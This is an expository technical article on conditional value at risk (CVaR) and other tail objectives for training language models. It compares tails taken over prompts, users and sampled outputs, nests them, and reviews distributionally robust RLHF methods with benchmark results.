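# Which randomness a tail objective ranges over: inputs, users or sampled outputs

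## Tail objectives and the three draws behind a score

A tail objective is a rule for training a model to improve its worst results instead of its average result. The best-known measure of a tail, conditional value at risk (CVaR), comes from finance. It is the average result across a portfolio's worst months, for example the worst 5 per cent. Risk managers use it because a portfolio with a good average return can still ruin its owner in one bad month. Researchers now also use CVaR to train language models, often to prevent rare but seriously harmful answers.

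The score of a language model's answer depends on three random draws: the prompt, the user who judges the answer, and the answer the model samples. "The worst 5 per cent" may therefore mean the hardest prompts, the worst-served users or the lowest-scoring samples.

### Training on the average

A tail objective replaces the average objective that comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training models on people's judgements of their answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes today's wider set of post-training techniques as having developed around RLHF.

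A language model takes a prompt x, such as a question, and assigns a probability to every possible output y. It then samples one output, so the same prompt can yield different answers. The model is called a policy, written π(y | x), when it is treated as a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over outputs.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual procedure. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good examples of the task. That model then produces pairs of answers to each prompt, and human labellers mark the answer they prefer. From these choices the developers fit a reward model, a network that gives a prompt and an answer a single number r(x, y). They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that labellers prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Labellers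 prefer an answer whose reward is one point higher about 73 per cent of the time, and one whose reward is two points higher about 88 per cent of the time. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the fine-tuned model, now called the policy, so that its sampled answers earn a high reward on average.

If the last stage pursued reward alone, the policy could drift towards strange outputs that the reward model overrates, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the starting model, which they call the reference policy. The full objective is to maximise

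E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) ),

averaged over prompts x from a dataset and outputs y from the policy. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, over the policy's own outputs, of log(π / π_ref). It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they part. The weight β sets the price.

This problem has an exact solution:

optimal π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / C(x),

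where C(x) makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising a model's answers as it generates them, gives a short derivation. Fix one prompt and set the derivative of the objective with respect to each output's probability to zero, with a multiplier to keep the total at one. The result is that log(π / π_ref) equals r/β plus a constant that is the same for every output. The objective is strictly concave, so no other solution exists.

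Suppose a prompt has two answers, and the reference policy gives probability 0.9 to the worse one (reward 0) and 0.1 to the better one (reward 1). With β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the better answer's weight by e², about 7.4, and its probability rises to 0.45. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000 and the probability exceeds 0.999. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that as β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those the reference policy can produce. The worse answer keeps some probability for any positive β.

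The formula describes an idealised, unrestricted policy that can set its output distribution separately for each prompt. A real network cannot quite do this, because one set of weights serves all prompts and the training algorithm only approximates the optimum. The algebra is the same whatever the source of the reward. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same objective and solution for human preferences and for automatic checks of correctness.

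Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same number to every reward for one prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy. Preference data that compares answers to the same prompt therefore cannot show whether that prompt's scores are high or low overall. An objective that ranks cases from different prompts against each other needs this information, unlike the average objective.

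### CVaR by hand

The α-quantile of a set of scores is the lowest score z such that at least a fraction α of cases score z or less. CVaR at level α is the average score in the worst fraction α of cases. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall* (another name for CVaR), calculate it by sorting the outcomes and averaging the lowest α share.

The ten equally likely scores 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 have an average of 5.8. At α = 0.2 the tail holds the two lowest scores, the quantile is 2, and CVaR is (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. At α = 1 the tail holds all ten scores, so CVaR is the average. At α = 0.25 the tail holds two and a half scores, so the third-lowest counts at half weight and CVaR is (1 + 2 + 0.5 × 4)/2.5 = 2. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, split a case in the same way for six equally likely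 losses with a tail of 5/12. The two worst losses get weight 2/5 each and the third worst gets 1/5.

The quantile marks where the tail begins but does not measure how bad the tail is. If the lowest of the ten scores fell from 1 to −50, the 0.2-quantile would still be 2, while CVaR would drop from 1.5 to −24.

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) and some other papers define CVaR more briefly as the average of all scores at or below the quantile. The two definitions agree for continuous scores but can differ when scores tie, as Acerbi and Tasche explain, and pass/fail scoring produces many ties. Suppose four of ten answers fail (score 0) and six pass (score 1). At α = 0.5 the quantile is 1, so the shorter definition averages all ten answers and gives 0.6. The worst half is four failures and one pass, which average 0.2.

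Pass/fail scores also cause trouble for training. At α = 0.2, the same ten answers have a CVaR of 0. Turning one or two failures into passes leaves it at 0, because at least two failures remain to fill the tail. Greenberg and colleagues call such a stretch of equal lowest scores a tail barrier, and show that the standard training gradient for CVaR vanishes when the barrier is wider than α.

The finance literature usually reverses the sign by measuring losses, so the bad tail is the upper one. It also often labels the level by the share of cases outside that tail, in which case 0.95 in a finance paper corresponds to α = 0.05 here.

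### Two equivalent forms

Sorting works for ten scores but is awkward inside a training run, where the scores change at every step. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a form that needs no sorting. They wrote it for losses; Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, state the version for rewards. With Z for the random score,

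CVaR at level α = max over η of { η − E[(η − Z)+] / α }.

Here η is a threshold and (η − Z)+ is the shortfall, the amount by which a score falls below the threshold, or zero if it does not. For the ten scores at α = 0.2, a threshold of 1 gives 1. A threshold of 2 leaves one score short by 1, so the average shortfall is 0.1 and the result is 2 − 0.1/0.2 = 1.5. Thresholds of 3 and 4 also give 1.5, and a threshold of 5 gives 1. The maximum, 1.5, is the CVaR found by hand. Raising η by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and the subtracted term by that amount times the share of cases already below η, divided by α. The result therefore stops increasing once that share reaches α.

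An optimiser can adjust the threshold and the decision together, and Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that doing so gives the same best decisions as optimising CVaR directly.

The second form replaces the threshold with weights:

CVaR at level α = min over w of E[w · Z], where 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/α and E[w] = 1.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, interpret conditional value at risk (CVaR) as the lowest average score an opponent can produce by changing how often each case occurs, without making any case more than 1/α times as likely as before. At α = 0.2 the cap is a factor of five, so a case with probability 0.1 can rise to 0.5 at most. The opponent puts probability 0.5 on the score of 1 and 0.5 on the score of 2, and the average is again 1.5. At α = 0.25 the cap is a factor of four, the three lowest scores get probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2,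 and the average is 2.

The weight form makes CVaR a kind of distributionally robust optimisation. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) define that field as the search for decisions that perform best under the worst distribution in an ambiguity set, a family of distributions consistent with what the decision-maker knows. In *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) describe the set for CVaR as every distribution whose likelihood ratio to the training distribution stays within a fixed bound. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) shows that when the tail is a whole number of data points, n, the worst distribution can be found among the uniform distributions over n points. For a tail of two cases out of ten, there are 45 possible pairs, and the worst distribution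 is uniform over the lowest-scoring pair.

CVaR can therefore also be read as a guarantee. If a model's CVaR at α = 0.2 is 1.5, its average score will be at least 1.5 however the proportions of the same cases change, as long as no case becomes more than five times as common. The usefulness of this guarantee depends on what counts as a case.

### What the policy sees and what it controls

In standard RLHF, the reward r(x, y) does not depend on the user. Labellers may disagree, but the reward model merges their judgements into one number per output. Writing the score as r(x, u, y), the reward that user u would give output y for prompt x, keeps users' judgements separate. Each score then depends on a prompt drawn from the stream of requests, a user drawn from the population, and an output sampled from the policy.

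The prompt is the policy's input, so the policy can treat each prompt differently, but it doesn't control which prompts arrive. Suppose a user pastes in a tenancy agreement written half in Welsh and half in English and asks whether the flat allows dogs. The model misreads the clause about pets on every attempt, and would do so for any user.

The policy usually isn't told who the user is or what they value, so everyone who types the same words gets answers drawn from the same distribution. If someone asks for a week of cheap dinners, the model may offer a sensible list built around pork and an oven. Most people are content with that list, but a Muslim student with a single hotplate can cook almost nothing on it, and asking again produces similar lists. If the student had mentioned the hotplate, or the application had attached a profile, that information would have been part of the prompt.

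Greenberg and colleagues use a maze to show the effect of this lack of information. Reaching the target earns 16 points, and the short route crosses a zone where, in one episode out of five, a guard demands a payment averaging 32. The short route is better on average, and the long route is better for CVaR. An agent that knew beforehand whether the guard was there could take the short route when it was safe. The agent in the maze is not told, so it has to use one policy for both kinds of episode. Similarly, a language model that cannot tell its users apart has to use one policy for all of them.

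The policy sets the probability of each output, though not which one is sampled. Suppose a parent asks for the dose of a common children's painkiller, and the model answers correctly 999 times in 1,000 but once puts the decimal point in the wrong place. Neither the prompt nor the parent explains the error, and another sample would almost certainly have been correct. Training can directly reduce the probability of the wrong answer, subject to the KL penalty for the change.

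The policy's control over its outputs sets them apart from the risks for which CVaR was first designed. In Rockafellar and Uryasev's portfolio problem, the distribution of market returns does not depend on what the investor buys. Prompts and users fit this model well enough, because the policy does not determine their distribution either. For them, the opponent who alters the odds represents a real possibility, such as a shift in what people ask or in who is asking. For outputs, the opponent represents bad luck in sampling, and each change to the policy also changes which outputs there are to rank and how often they occur.

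"CVaR of the reward" is therefore incomplete without specifying the draw. A single CVaR can also cover several sources of chance. Rigter and colleagues consider an automated taxi whose journey time depends on the day's traffic, which is unknown at the start, and on luck with lights and crossings. When they take CVaR over the total journey time, the cap of 1/α applies to the product of the reweightings for traffic and for luck. An opponent that makes heavy traffic more likely by the full factor of 1/α therefore cannot also make red lights more likely in that traffic.

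Both kinds of choice appear in work on language models. Liu and colleagues take CVaR over the answers sampled for each prompt, then average over prompts. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) takes CVaR over whole trajectories, each of which begins with a randomly drawn prompt. A prompt whose answers are all equally poor can fill the trajectory-level tail by itself, whereas it is only one prompt among many in Liu and colleagues' average.

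## Five tails of the same scores compared

A model that gives a bad answer to one request in a hundred might fail on the same few prompts every time, fail the same few users every time, or fail anybody at random. The average score is 0.99 for all three patterns, but tail objectives can give them very different values, depending on what the developer averages before picking out the worst cases.

### The five definitions

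Write E[ r | x ] for the average score of prompt x over the users who send it and the outputs the policy may sample. The prompt tail is

CVaR over x of E[ r | x ].

The developer averages the scores for each prompt, ranks the prompts by that average, and then takes the mean of the worst fraction α. A prompt that fails half the time averages 0.5, whether the failures come from bad samples or from dissatisfied users.

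The user tail is

CVaR over u of E[ r | u ],

where the average runs over everything user u asks and every answer the policy may sample. If u stands for a group of users, each group counts according to its share of the population.

The output tail ranks outputs separately for each prompt:

E over x of { CVaR over y of E[ r | x, y ] }.

Here E[ r | x, y ] is users' average judgement of a particular output. The developer averages over users, then takes the worst fraction α of the outputs the policy may sample for each prompt, then averages over prompts. Every prompt therefore contributes its own tail, even prompts the model handles well.

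The pooled tail involves no averaging before the ranking:

CVaR over (x, u, y) of r(x, u, y).

Every scored case goes into one heap, and the tail is the worst fraction α of the heap.

A nested tail is a tail of tails. The version with prompts outside and outputs inside is

CVaR over x of { CVaR over y of E[ r | x, y ] }.

This nested tail differs from the output tail only in its last step, which takes the worst prompts instead of averaging over all prompts. Other nestings are possible, such as users inside prompts, and the two levels can use different values of α. Below, "the nested tail" means prompts outside, outputs inside and the same α for both.

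### Three models with the same average

In this comparison, a good answer scores 1, a bad answer scores 0, and α = 1%. Model A always fails on 1% of prompts, as with the half-Welsh tenancy agreement. Model B fails on 1% of samples for every prompt, as with the misplaced decimal point. Model C always fails for 1% of users, whatever they ask. For now, we assume that all users send the same mix of prompts.

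| Model | Mean | Prompt tail | User tail | Output tail | Nested tail | Pooled tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fails on 1% of prompts | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| B: fails on 1% of samples | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C: fails 1% of users | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |

Under model A, 1 per cent of prompts average 0 and the rest average 1, so the prompt tail is 0. The output tail is 0 for the failing prompts and 1 for all others, which averages to 0.99. Each user sends a failing prompt once in a hundred requests, so no user has an unusually low average score.

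Model B's average score is 0.99 for every prompt and every user. Its failures are visible only when the developer ranks many samples for the same prompt, because the worst 1 per cent of those samples are all failures.

Model C has an output tail of 0.99 only because the definition averages over users before taking the tail. Every output pleases 99 per cent of users, so all outputs tie at 0.99. If the developer ranked individual ratings within each prompt, complaints from the other 1 per cent would fill every prompt's tail and model C would score 0, like model B. In practice, the developer ends up ranking individual ratings whenever each sampled output gets a single rating from a randomly chosen user.

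The pooled tail is 0 for all three models because their pooled scores are identical, with 99 ones for every zero. No other statistic of the pooled scores, such as the variance, a quantile or CVaR at another level, can separate the models either. Yet repeating a failed prompt almost always gives a success under model B, and never does under A or C. With only one scored answer per prompt, A and B produce the same data, so telling them apart requires repeated samples from the same prompt.

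The table changes if the users in one small group, who make up 1% of traffic, send all the failing prompts and nothing else. Model A's user tail then falls to 0 as well, and its prompt tail and user tail describe the same failure. Widening the tail to α = 5% also changes the table, by reducing the contrast between entries. Failures then make up a fifth of the pooled tail, so its value rises to 0.8. A's prompt tail, B's output tail and C's user tail also rise to 0.8, while the entries of 0.99 don't change.

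### Why pooling gives the lower value

The weight form of CVaR gives a short proof that the pooled tail is never above the prompt, user or output tail. In this form, the pooled tail is the minimum of E[ w · r ] over all weights w(x, u, y) that lie between 0 and 1/α and average 1 overall.

For the prompt tail, the opponent picks a weight w(x) for every prompt under the same limits and minimises the average of w(x) · E[ r | x ]. This average equals E[ w(x) · r ], so the opponent is solving the pooled problem with the extra restriction that all cases with the same prompt must have the same weight. For the user tail, all cases with the same user must have the same weight. For the output tail, the weight w(x, y) may depend on the prompt and the output but not on the user, and it must average 1 within each prompt, so the opponent cannot make any prompt more common.

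The pooled problem allows every weighting that meets any one of these restrictions. A minimum over a larger set cannot be higher, so the pooled tail is at or below the other three. Those three have no fixed order. In the table, the lowest of the three is the prompt tail for A, the output tail for B and the user tail for C.

Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2011), in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, prove the same ordering for events that unfold in two stages, such as a prompt followed by an answer. Their result covers all distortion risk measures, a family that weights outcomes by rank and includes CVaR. Applying such a measure at one stage and a plain average at the other never gives a higher risk than applying the measure once to the final outcomes. They also give two small examples that differ in which of the two averaged versions gives the higher risk. Like models A and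 B, both examples have two prompts, two answers per prompt and a tail of one half.

The pooled tail can differ greatly from the others. Measured as a loss (1 minus the score), model A's pooled tail is 1 and its output tail is 0.01, a ratio of 100. Iancu and colleagues derive a formula for the largest ratio that non-negative losses can produce. For 100 equally likely prompts with 100 equally likely answers each, and α = 1%, the largest ratio of the pooled tail to either the output tail or the prompt tail is 100. Models A and B reach this maximum.

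A lower tail value is not necessarily a better guide to training. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) compares the prompt tail with the pooled tail for problems where a model predicts a label from an input. Its "marginal" objective averages the loss for each input before finding the worst inputs, while its "joint" objective ranks the raw losses. The joint loss is an upper bound on the marginal loss, and the two are equal when the input fully determines the label. Duchi and colleagues consider the joint objective too conservative, because a high loss may come from random noise in the label rather than from the model handling the input badly. In their toy regression problem, only the marginal objective selects a line that fits both the positive and the negative inputs.

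For language models, how strong this objection is depends on where the leftover randomness comes from. If a good answer gets a low score because a labeller pressed the wrong button, the pooled tail directs training at noise. But if the policy sampled a wrong dose for a painkiller, the low score reflects a real error that the policy can learn to make less often, and the prompt tail hides that error by averaging it away.

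### When a nested tail is milder than a pooled one

Taking a tail of tails sounds like the strictest choice. Iancu and colleagues report that practitioners often hold this view, and prove it wrong.

Suppose that α = 10%, that 5% of prompts always fail, that every other prompt fails on 4% of samples, and that all users agree. The mean is 0.95 × 0.96 = 0.912, and the tails are as follows.

| Tail | What it contains | Value |
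|---|---|---|
| Output | For the always-failing prompts, 0. For the others, 4 points of failures and 6 of successes, or 0.6. Average: 0.95 × 0.6 | 0.57 |
| Prompt | Half always-failing prompts at 0, half ordinary prompts at 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Nested | Half always-failing prompts at 0, half ordinary prompts at 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Pooled | 8.8 points of failures (5 from the always-failing prompts, 3.8 from the rest) and 1.2 of successes | 0.12 |

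The nested tail is always below the prompt tail and the output tail because it replaces an average in each of them with a tail. But it is well above the pooled tail.

A decomposition by Pflug and Pichler (2016), in *Time-consistent decisions and temporal decomposition of coherent risk functionals*, explains the difference. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, restate it for rewards and give a simple proof. Let p(x) be the share of requests that prompt x makes up, and q(x) the share the opponent gives it, which may be at most p(x)/α. Then the pooled tail at level α equals

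min over q of Σ q(x) · { CVaR at level α · q(x)/p(x) of the scores for x }.

In the example, the opponent raises the share of always-failing prompts from 5 to 50 per cent of requests. The inner level for these prompts becomes 0.1 × 0.5/0.05 = 1, so all of their answers count. The share of ordinary prompts falls from 95 to 50 per cent, and their inner level becomes 0.1 × 0.5/0.95, or about 5.3 per cent. Failures make up 76 per cent of that tail, so its value is 0.24. The total is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12, which equals the pooled tail value found by counting.

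The pooled tail is thus a kind of nested tail whose inner level varies by prompt. When the opponent makes a prompt rarer, it can concentrate more on that prompt's few bad answers. The nested tail fixes the inner level at 10 per cent for every prompt, so failures on an ordinary prompt can become at most ten times as common, whereas they become 19 times as common in the pooled problem.

A nested tail can be harsher or more lenient than a pooled one. Iancu and colleagues show both cases with four equally likely prompts, four equally likely answers to each and a tail of the worst 75 per cent. Their costs of 1 and 0 are read here as failures and successes, so each tail value is a success rate. One model fails on every answer to two of the prompts and on half the answers to the other two. Its nested tail is 1/9, which is more lenient than its pooled tail of 0. Another model fails on three of the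 four answers to three prompts and never fails on the fourth prompt. Its nested tail is 0, which is harsher than its pooled tail of 1/4.

A developer who stores scores without recording which prompt each belongs to can compute a pooled tail but not a nested one. If the failures in the main example were spread evenly, so that every prompt failed on 8.8 per cent of samples, the pooled scores, their mean and the pooled tail would not change, but the nested tail would drop from 0.30 to 0.12. *Time consistency of dynamic risk measures* proves a more general result about law-invariant risk measures, which depend only on the distribution of outcomes. Nesting law-invariant coherent measures, a broad class that includes CVaR, gives another law-invariant measure only for the plain average and the single worst case.

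### How harsh a nest can be, and the order of its stages

The nested tail at α is never below the pooled tail at α². For example, the worst 10 per cent of answers to the worst 10 per cent of prompts make up 1 per cent of all cases. The pooled tail at 1 per cent consists of the worst 1 per cent of cases across all prompts, so it cannot be higher than the nested tail at 10 per cent. Each stage of the nested tail can make a case up to 1/α times as common, so the two stages together can make it at most 1/α² times as common, which is also the limit for the pooled tail at α².

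Iancu and colleagues state that, for unequal levels, the nested value is never below the pooled tail at α as long as the product of the outer and inner levels is at least α. Using √α at both stages makes the product exactly α. In the main example, this gives tails of about 32 per cent at each stage and a nested value of 0.74, compared with 0.12 for the pooled tail. Xin and Shapiro (2012) also study upper and lower bounds for nests of this kind in *Bounds for nested law invariant coherent risk measures*.

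The product rule extends to any number of stages, which matters for methods that nest risk measures inside a single answer. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), for example, applies a risk measure at each token, the unit of text a model generates at one step. A level that looks mild at each stage can permit a very harsh total. With 100 nested CVaR stages at 95 per cent each, the product is 0.95 to the power 100, or about 0.6 per cent, so the rule guarantees only that the result is no lower than the pooled tail at 0.6 per cent.

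The opposite guarantee, that the nested value is never above the pooled tail at α, requires a much more extreme measure. Iancu and colleagues show that the inner stage must take the single worst answer for every prompt that makes up no more than 1 − α of requests. At α = 10%, this covers any prompt with up to 90 per cent of traffic, which in practice means all of them. A language model gives some probability to almost any string, so the single worst answer to almost any prompt is dreadful, and a measure built on it is a poor guide to how the model behaves. Taking the single worst prompt in the outer stage and an ordinary CVaR in the inner stage does not give the guarantee.

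The order of the stages also matters. One example has four equally likely prompts, two equally likely users, Anna and Ben, and a tail of one half. The model fails for Anna only on the first prompt and for Ben only on the second, and every other score is 1.

With prompts outside and users inside, the worst half of users is Anna for the first prompt and Ben for the second, and each scores that prompt 0. These two prompts are the worst half of prompts, so the nested value is 0. With users outside and prompts inside, Anna's and Ben's worst halves of prompts each contain one failure and one success, which average 0.5, so the nested value is 0.5.

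Putting prompts outside is the right order for a developer who worries that some kinds of request always leave somebody badly served. Putting users outside is right if the worry is that somebody is badly served across much of what they ask. Neither order is mathematically more correct, so Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) treat the order as a modelling choice in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*. They add that the order stops mattering when one of the two stages is a plain average, but the Anna and Ben example contradicts this. Averaging over prompts and then taking the worse-off user gives 0.75, while taking the worse-off user for each prompt and then averaging gives 0.5.

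### From comparing models to training them

Raising a model's output tail on every prompt can lower its pooled tail. Suppose two prompts are equally likely, each has two equally likely answers, and the tail is the lowest-scoring half. An erratic model scores 0 and 10 on the first prompt and 6 and 6 on the second. A steady model scores 1 and 1 on the first and 7 and 7 on the second. The steady model has the better output tail on both prompts (1 against 0, and 7 against 6). But its pooled tail, the average of its two lowest scores, is only 1, while the erratic model's is (0 + 6)/2 = 3.

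An update that improves the worst answers to every prompt can therefore lower the pooled tail. Here the steady model no longer gives the excellent answer to the first prompt, which had kept that prompt's share of the pooled tail small. Pflug and Pichler call this time inconsistency, meaning that one option looks less risky than another now but riskier after the next piece of information, whatever it is. In this case the information is which prompt has arrived. They also show that only the plain average and the single worst case are free of the problem if the measure stays the same at each stage, instead of shifting as in their decomposition. A nested tail avoids the problem because the outer stage depends on each prompt's scores only through that prompt's output tail. The nested tail is 0 for the erratic model and 1 for the steady one.

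Time inconsistency also makes it harder to find the best policy. The decomposition into shifted levels gives the correct pooled tail for any fixed policy, but Hau and colleagues prove that it can fail to find the best one, however finely the method divides the levels. Reinforcement learning researchers had used it for this purpose for several years, solving each situation separately at each possible level and then combining the results.

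Their counterexample can be restated with prompts. Two prompts are equally common, and the tail is the worst half of cases. On the first prompt, the model can give a bold answer, which 60 per cent of users score at 100 and 40 per cent at −50, or a safe answer, which everybody scores at 0. On the second, its only answer scores 10. If the model is bold, the worst half consists of the 20 per cent of all cases that score −50 and another 30 per cent that score 10, so the pooled tail is −14. If it is safe, the worst half is all zeros and the pooled tail is 0. Mixing the two answers does no better, so the best possible value is 0.

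The prompt-by-prompt calculation gives 4. In this calculation, the opponent fixes the shares q first, and the best answer is then chosen for those shares. If the opponent gives the first prompt less than 60 per cent, the safe answer is better. Above 60 per cent, the bold answer is better, because the inner tail is then wide enough to include many of the scores of 100. At exactly 60 per cent the two answers tie at 0, and the second prompt contributes 0.4 × 10 = 4. But a real policy is fixed before the opponent chooses. The opponent then puts all the weight on the first prompt if the policy is safe, and 40 per cent if it is bold.

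*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) traces the failure to the "CVaR evaluation gap", the difference between the value the calculation assigns to a policy that depends on the running level and that policy's actual CVaR. The error affected several published algorithms, including the one by Rigter and colleagues, but their interpretation of CVaR as an opponent with capped odds is still valid.

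The threshold form of CVaR avoids the error. Choosing the policy and choosing the threshold are both maximisations, so their order does not matter. For any fixed threshold, the objective is an ordinary average, so an unrestricted policy can handle each prompt separately. In the example, the safe answer gives 0 at every threshold from 0 to 10, and the bold answer never gives more than −14. Only the threshold links the prompts, since it must be the same for all of them. Hau and colleagues confirm that their result does not invalidate methods built on this form.

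## The tail over prompts: hard inputs

The prompt tail measures how a model performs on the requests it handles worst. Maximising it means training on the mix of prompts that the opponent in the weight form of CVaR would choose. The opponent multiplies each prompt's usual share by a weight q(x), which can be at most 1/α. If half-Welsh tenancy agreements make up 1 per cent of requests and α is 5 per cent, they can make up 20 per cent of the new mix, while prompts that the model answers well drop out. Once the model improves on tenancy agreements, it may do worst on other prompts, and the weight moves to those.

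Developers can use such weights to prepare a model for a change in what people ask. A model trained on general chat may later serve a letting agency, where many prompts involve tenancy agreements.

### Robust RLHF step by step

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, apply this idea to both stages of RLHF.

The first stage fits the reward model to triples of a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Ordinary training minimises the average of

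−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ),

where the logistic function σ gives the Bradley–Terry probability of preference. The loss is high when the reward model favours the answer that people rejected. The robust version minimises the highest average loss over all distributions of triples within a distance ρ of the training data. This worst case covers more than prompts, because the opponent can also favour particular answers and particular labels.

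In the second stage, the policy maximises

min over D of E[ r̂(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ],

where r̂ is the reward model from the first stage, the prompts x come from D, and the outputs y come from the policy. D ranges over prompt distributions within ρ of the training prompts. The KL penalty sits inside the worst case, so the opponent ranks prompts by reward minus penalty.

Mandal and colleagues mainly use total variation distance, which is the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. The opponent does best by moving a share ρ of the weight from the highest-scoring prompts to the single lowest-scoring one. With the ten scores 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 and ρ = 0.2, the prompts scoring 9 and 10 lose all their weight, and the weight on the prompt scoring 1 rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The average falls from 5.8 to 4.1. CVaR at α = 0.2 is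 much lower, at 1.5, but it limits the weight any one prompt can have. Total variation has no such limit, so at ρ = 1 all the weight goes to the lowest-scoring prompt.

Finding the worst weights for a whole dataset at every step would be too slow, so Mandal and colleagues do it one minibatch at a time. For the reward model, they:

1. draw n triples and compute the loss on each;
2. find the weights, within ρ of equal weights, that make the weighted loss highest;
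3. take a gradient step on that weighted loss.

For the policy, they draw n prompts, sample one answer to each from the current policy, and look for the weights that minimize reward minus penalty. The worst cases in a small batch may be milder than those in the full dataset, so each batch tends to understate the problem. They bound this error for the reward model and show that it shrinks as the batch grows.

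The score of a single answer is a noisy estimate of a prompt's average score. One unlucky sample can give an easy prompt extra weight, which makes the method act more like one that targets the pooled tail.

The convergence proofs assume a reward that is linear in fixed features and a similarly simple policy. For real language models, Mandal and colleagues use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update. In their main version, they multiply each answer's reward or advantage (an estimate of how much better the answer did than expected) by its weight.

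### Results on new prompts

Mandal and colleagues trained two open models, Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B, on Unified-Feedback, a collection of preference comparisons, and tested them on other datasets. A model is correct if it favours the answer people preferred. The researchers also tried a robust version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

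| Trained model and test | Standard | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma reward model, RewardBench | 72.3 | 72.7 | 72.9 | 61.0 | 46.4 |
| Mistral reward model, RewardBench | 79.3 | 77.6 | 78.8 | 69.1 | 66.4 |
| Gemma PPO policy, MT-Bench | 59.9 | 61.6 | 59.5 | 59.6 | 59.6 |
| Mistral PPO policy, MT-Bench | 31.3 | 57.8 | 57.0 | 44.3 | 32.9 |
| Gemma DPO policy, MT-Bench | 61.1 | 61.9 | 62.5 | 64.4 | 62.5 |
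| Mistral DPO policy, MT-Bench | 67.7 | 67.9 | 69.4 | 72.1 | 73.2 |

The evidence for the robust reward model is weak. The best Gemma version beats the standard one by 0.6 points, but each score has a standard error of about half a point, and no Mistral version beats the standard one. Mandal and colleagues highlight a gain of 23.4 points on a mathematics subset at ρ = 0.4, but this comes from a single run. Over five runs at the same setting, the robust model averaged 52.1 per cent accuracy on all reasoning tasks, against 66.8 per cent for the standard model.

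The Gemma policy trained with PPO gained most on RewardBench's reasoning tasks, where accuracy rose from 45.9 to 55.9 per cent at ρ = 0.1. All of that gain came from mathematics, where accuracy rose from 14.1 to 38.3 per cent, while accuracy fell on each of the six programming subsets. The standard Mistral policy scored well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers. Its training had probably gone wrong, so the large gains over it are weak evidence about robustness.

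DPO gives the most consistent improvement. It also raised Gemma's accuracy on held-out Unified-Feedback data, from 60.9 to 64.5 per cent at ρ = 1. Protection against a shift in prompts would not by itself improve results on the original distribution, so the reweighting probably helped the model learn in some other way. Mandal and colleagues say they do not know why robust training should help with reasoning. They report average accuracy on new datasets, not the average over the worst prompts.

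### What other robust methods reweight

Several other distributionally robust methods define their worst cases over different things. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) take the worst case over the joint distribution of prompts, answer pairs and preference labels, to protect against a change in what people prefer. In *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, Sahu and Wells (2026) treat each case as a prompt, two sampled answers and the observed gap between their rewards. They rank these cases by how badly the policy's probabilities predict the gap, so a prompt with two terrible answers can have a loss of zero if the prediction is right.

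*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) takes the worst case over pieces of answers. The method cuts each sampled answer into at most eight pieces, at points where the model gave the next token a probability below 0.05. It scores each piece by the average PPO loss of its tokens and gives more weight to the pieces with the highest losses. This raised accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 by up to 4.4 points over the same method without reweighting. One version raised accuracy on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench from 37.8 to 40.5 per cent but lowered it on another, HumanEval, from 87.8 to 85.4 per cent.

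The PPO loss compares the result of choosing a token with the result the policy usually gets from the same point. If every answer to a prompt is equally bad, the advantages are close to zero and the prompt gets no extra weight. Jin and colleagues' method therefore strengthens training on weak passages within answers, but may do nothing for a prompt that the model always fails.

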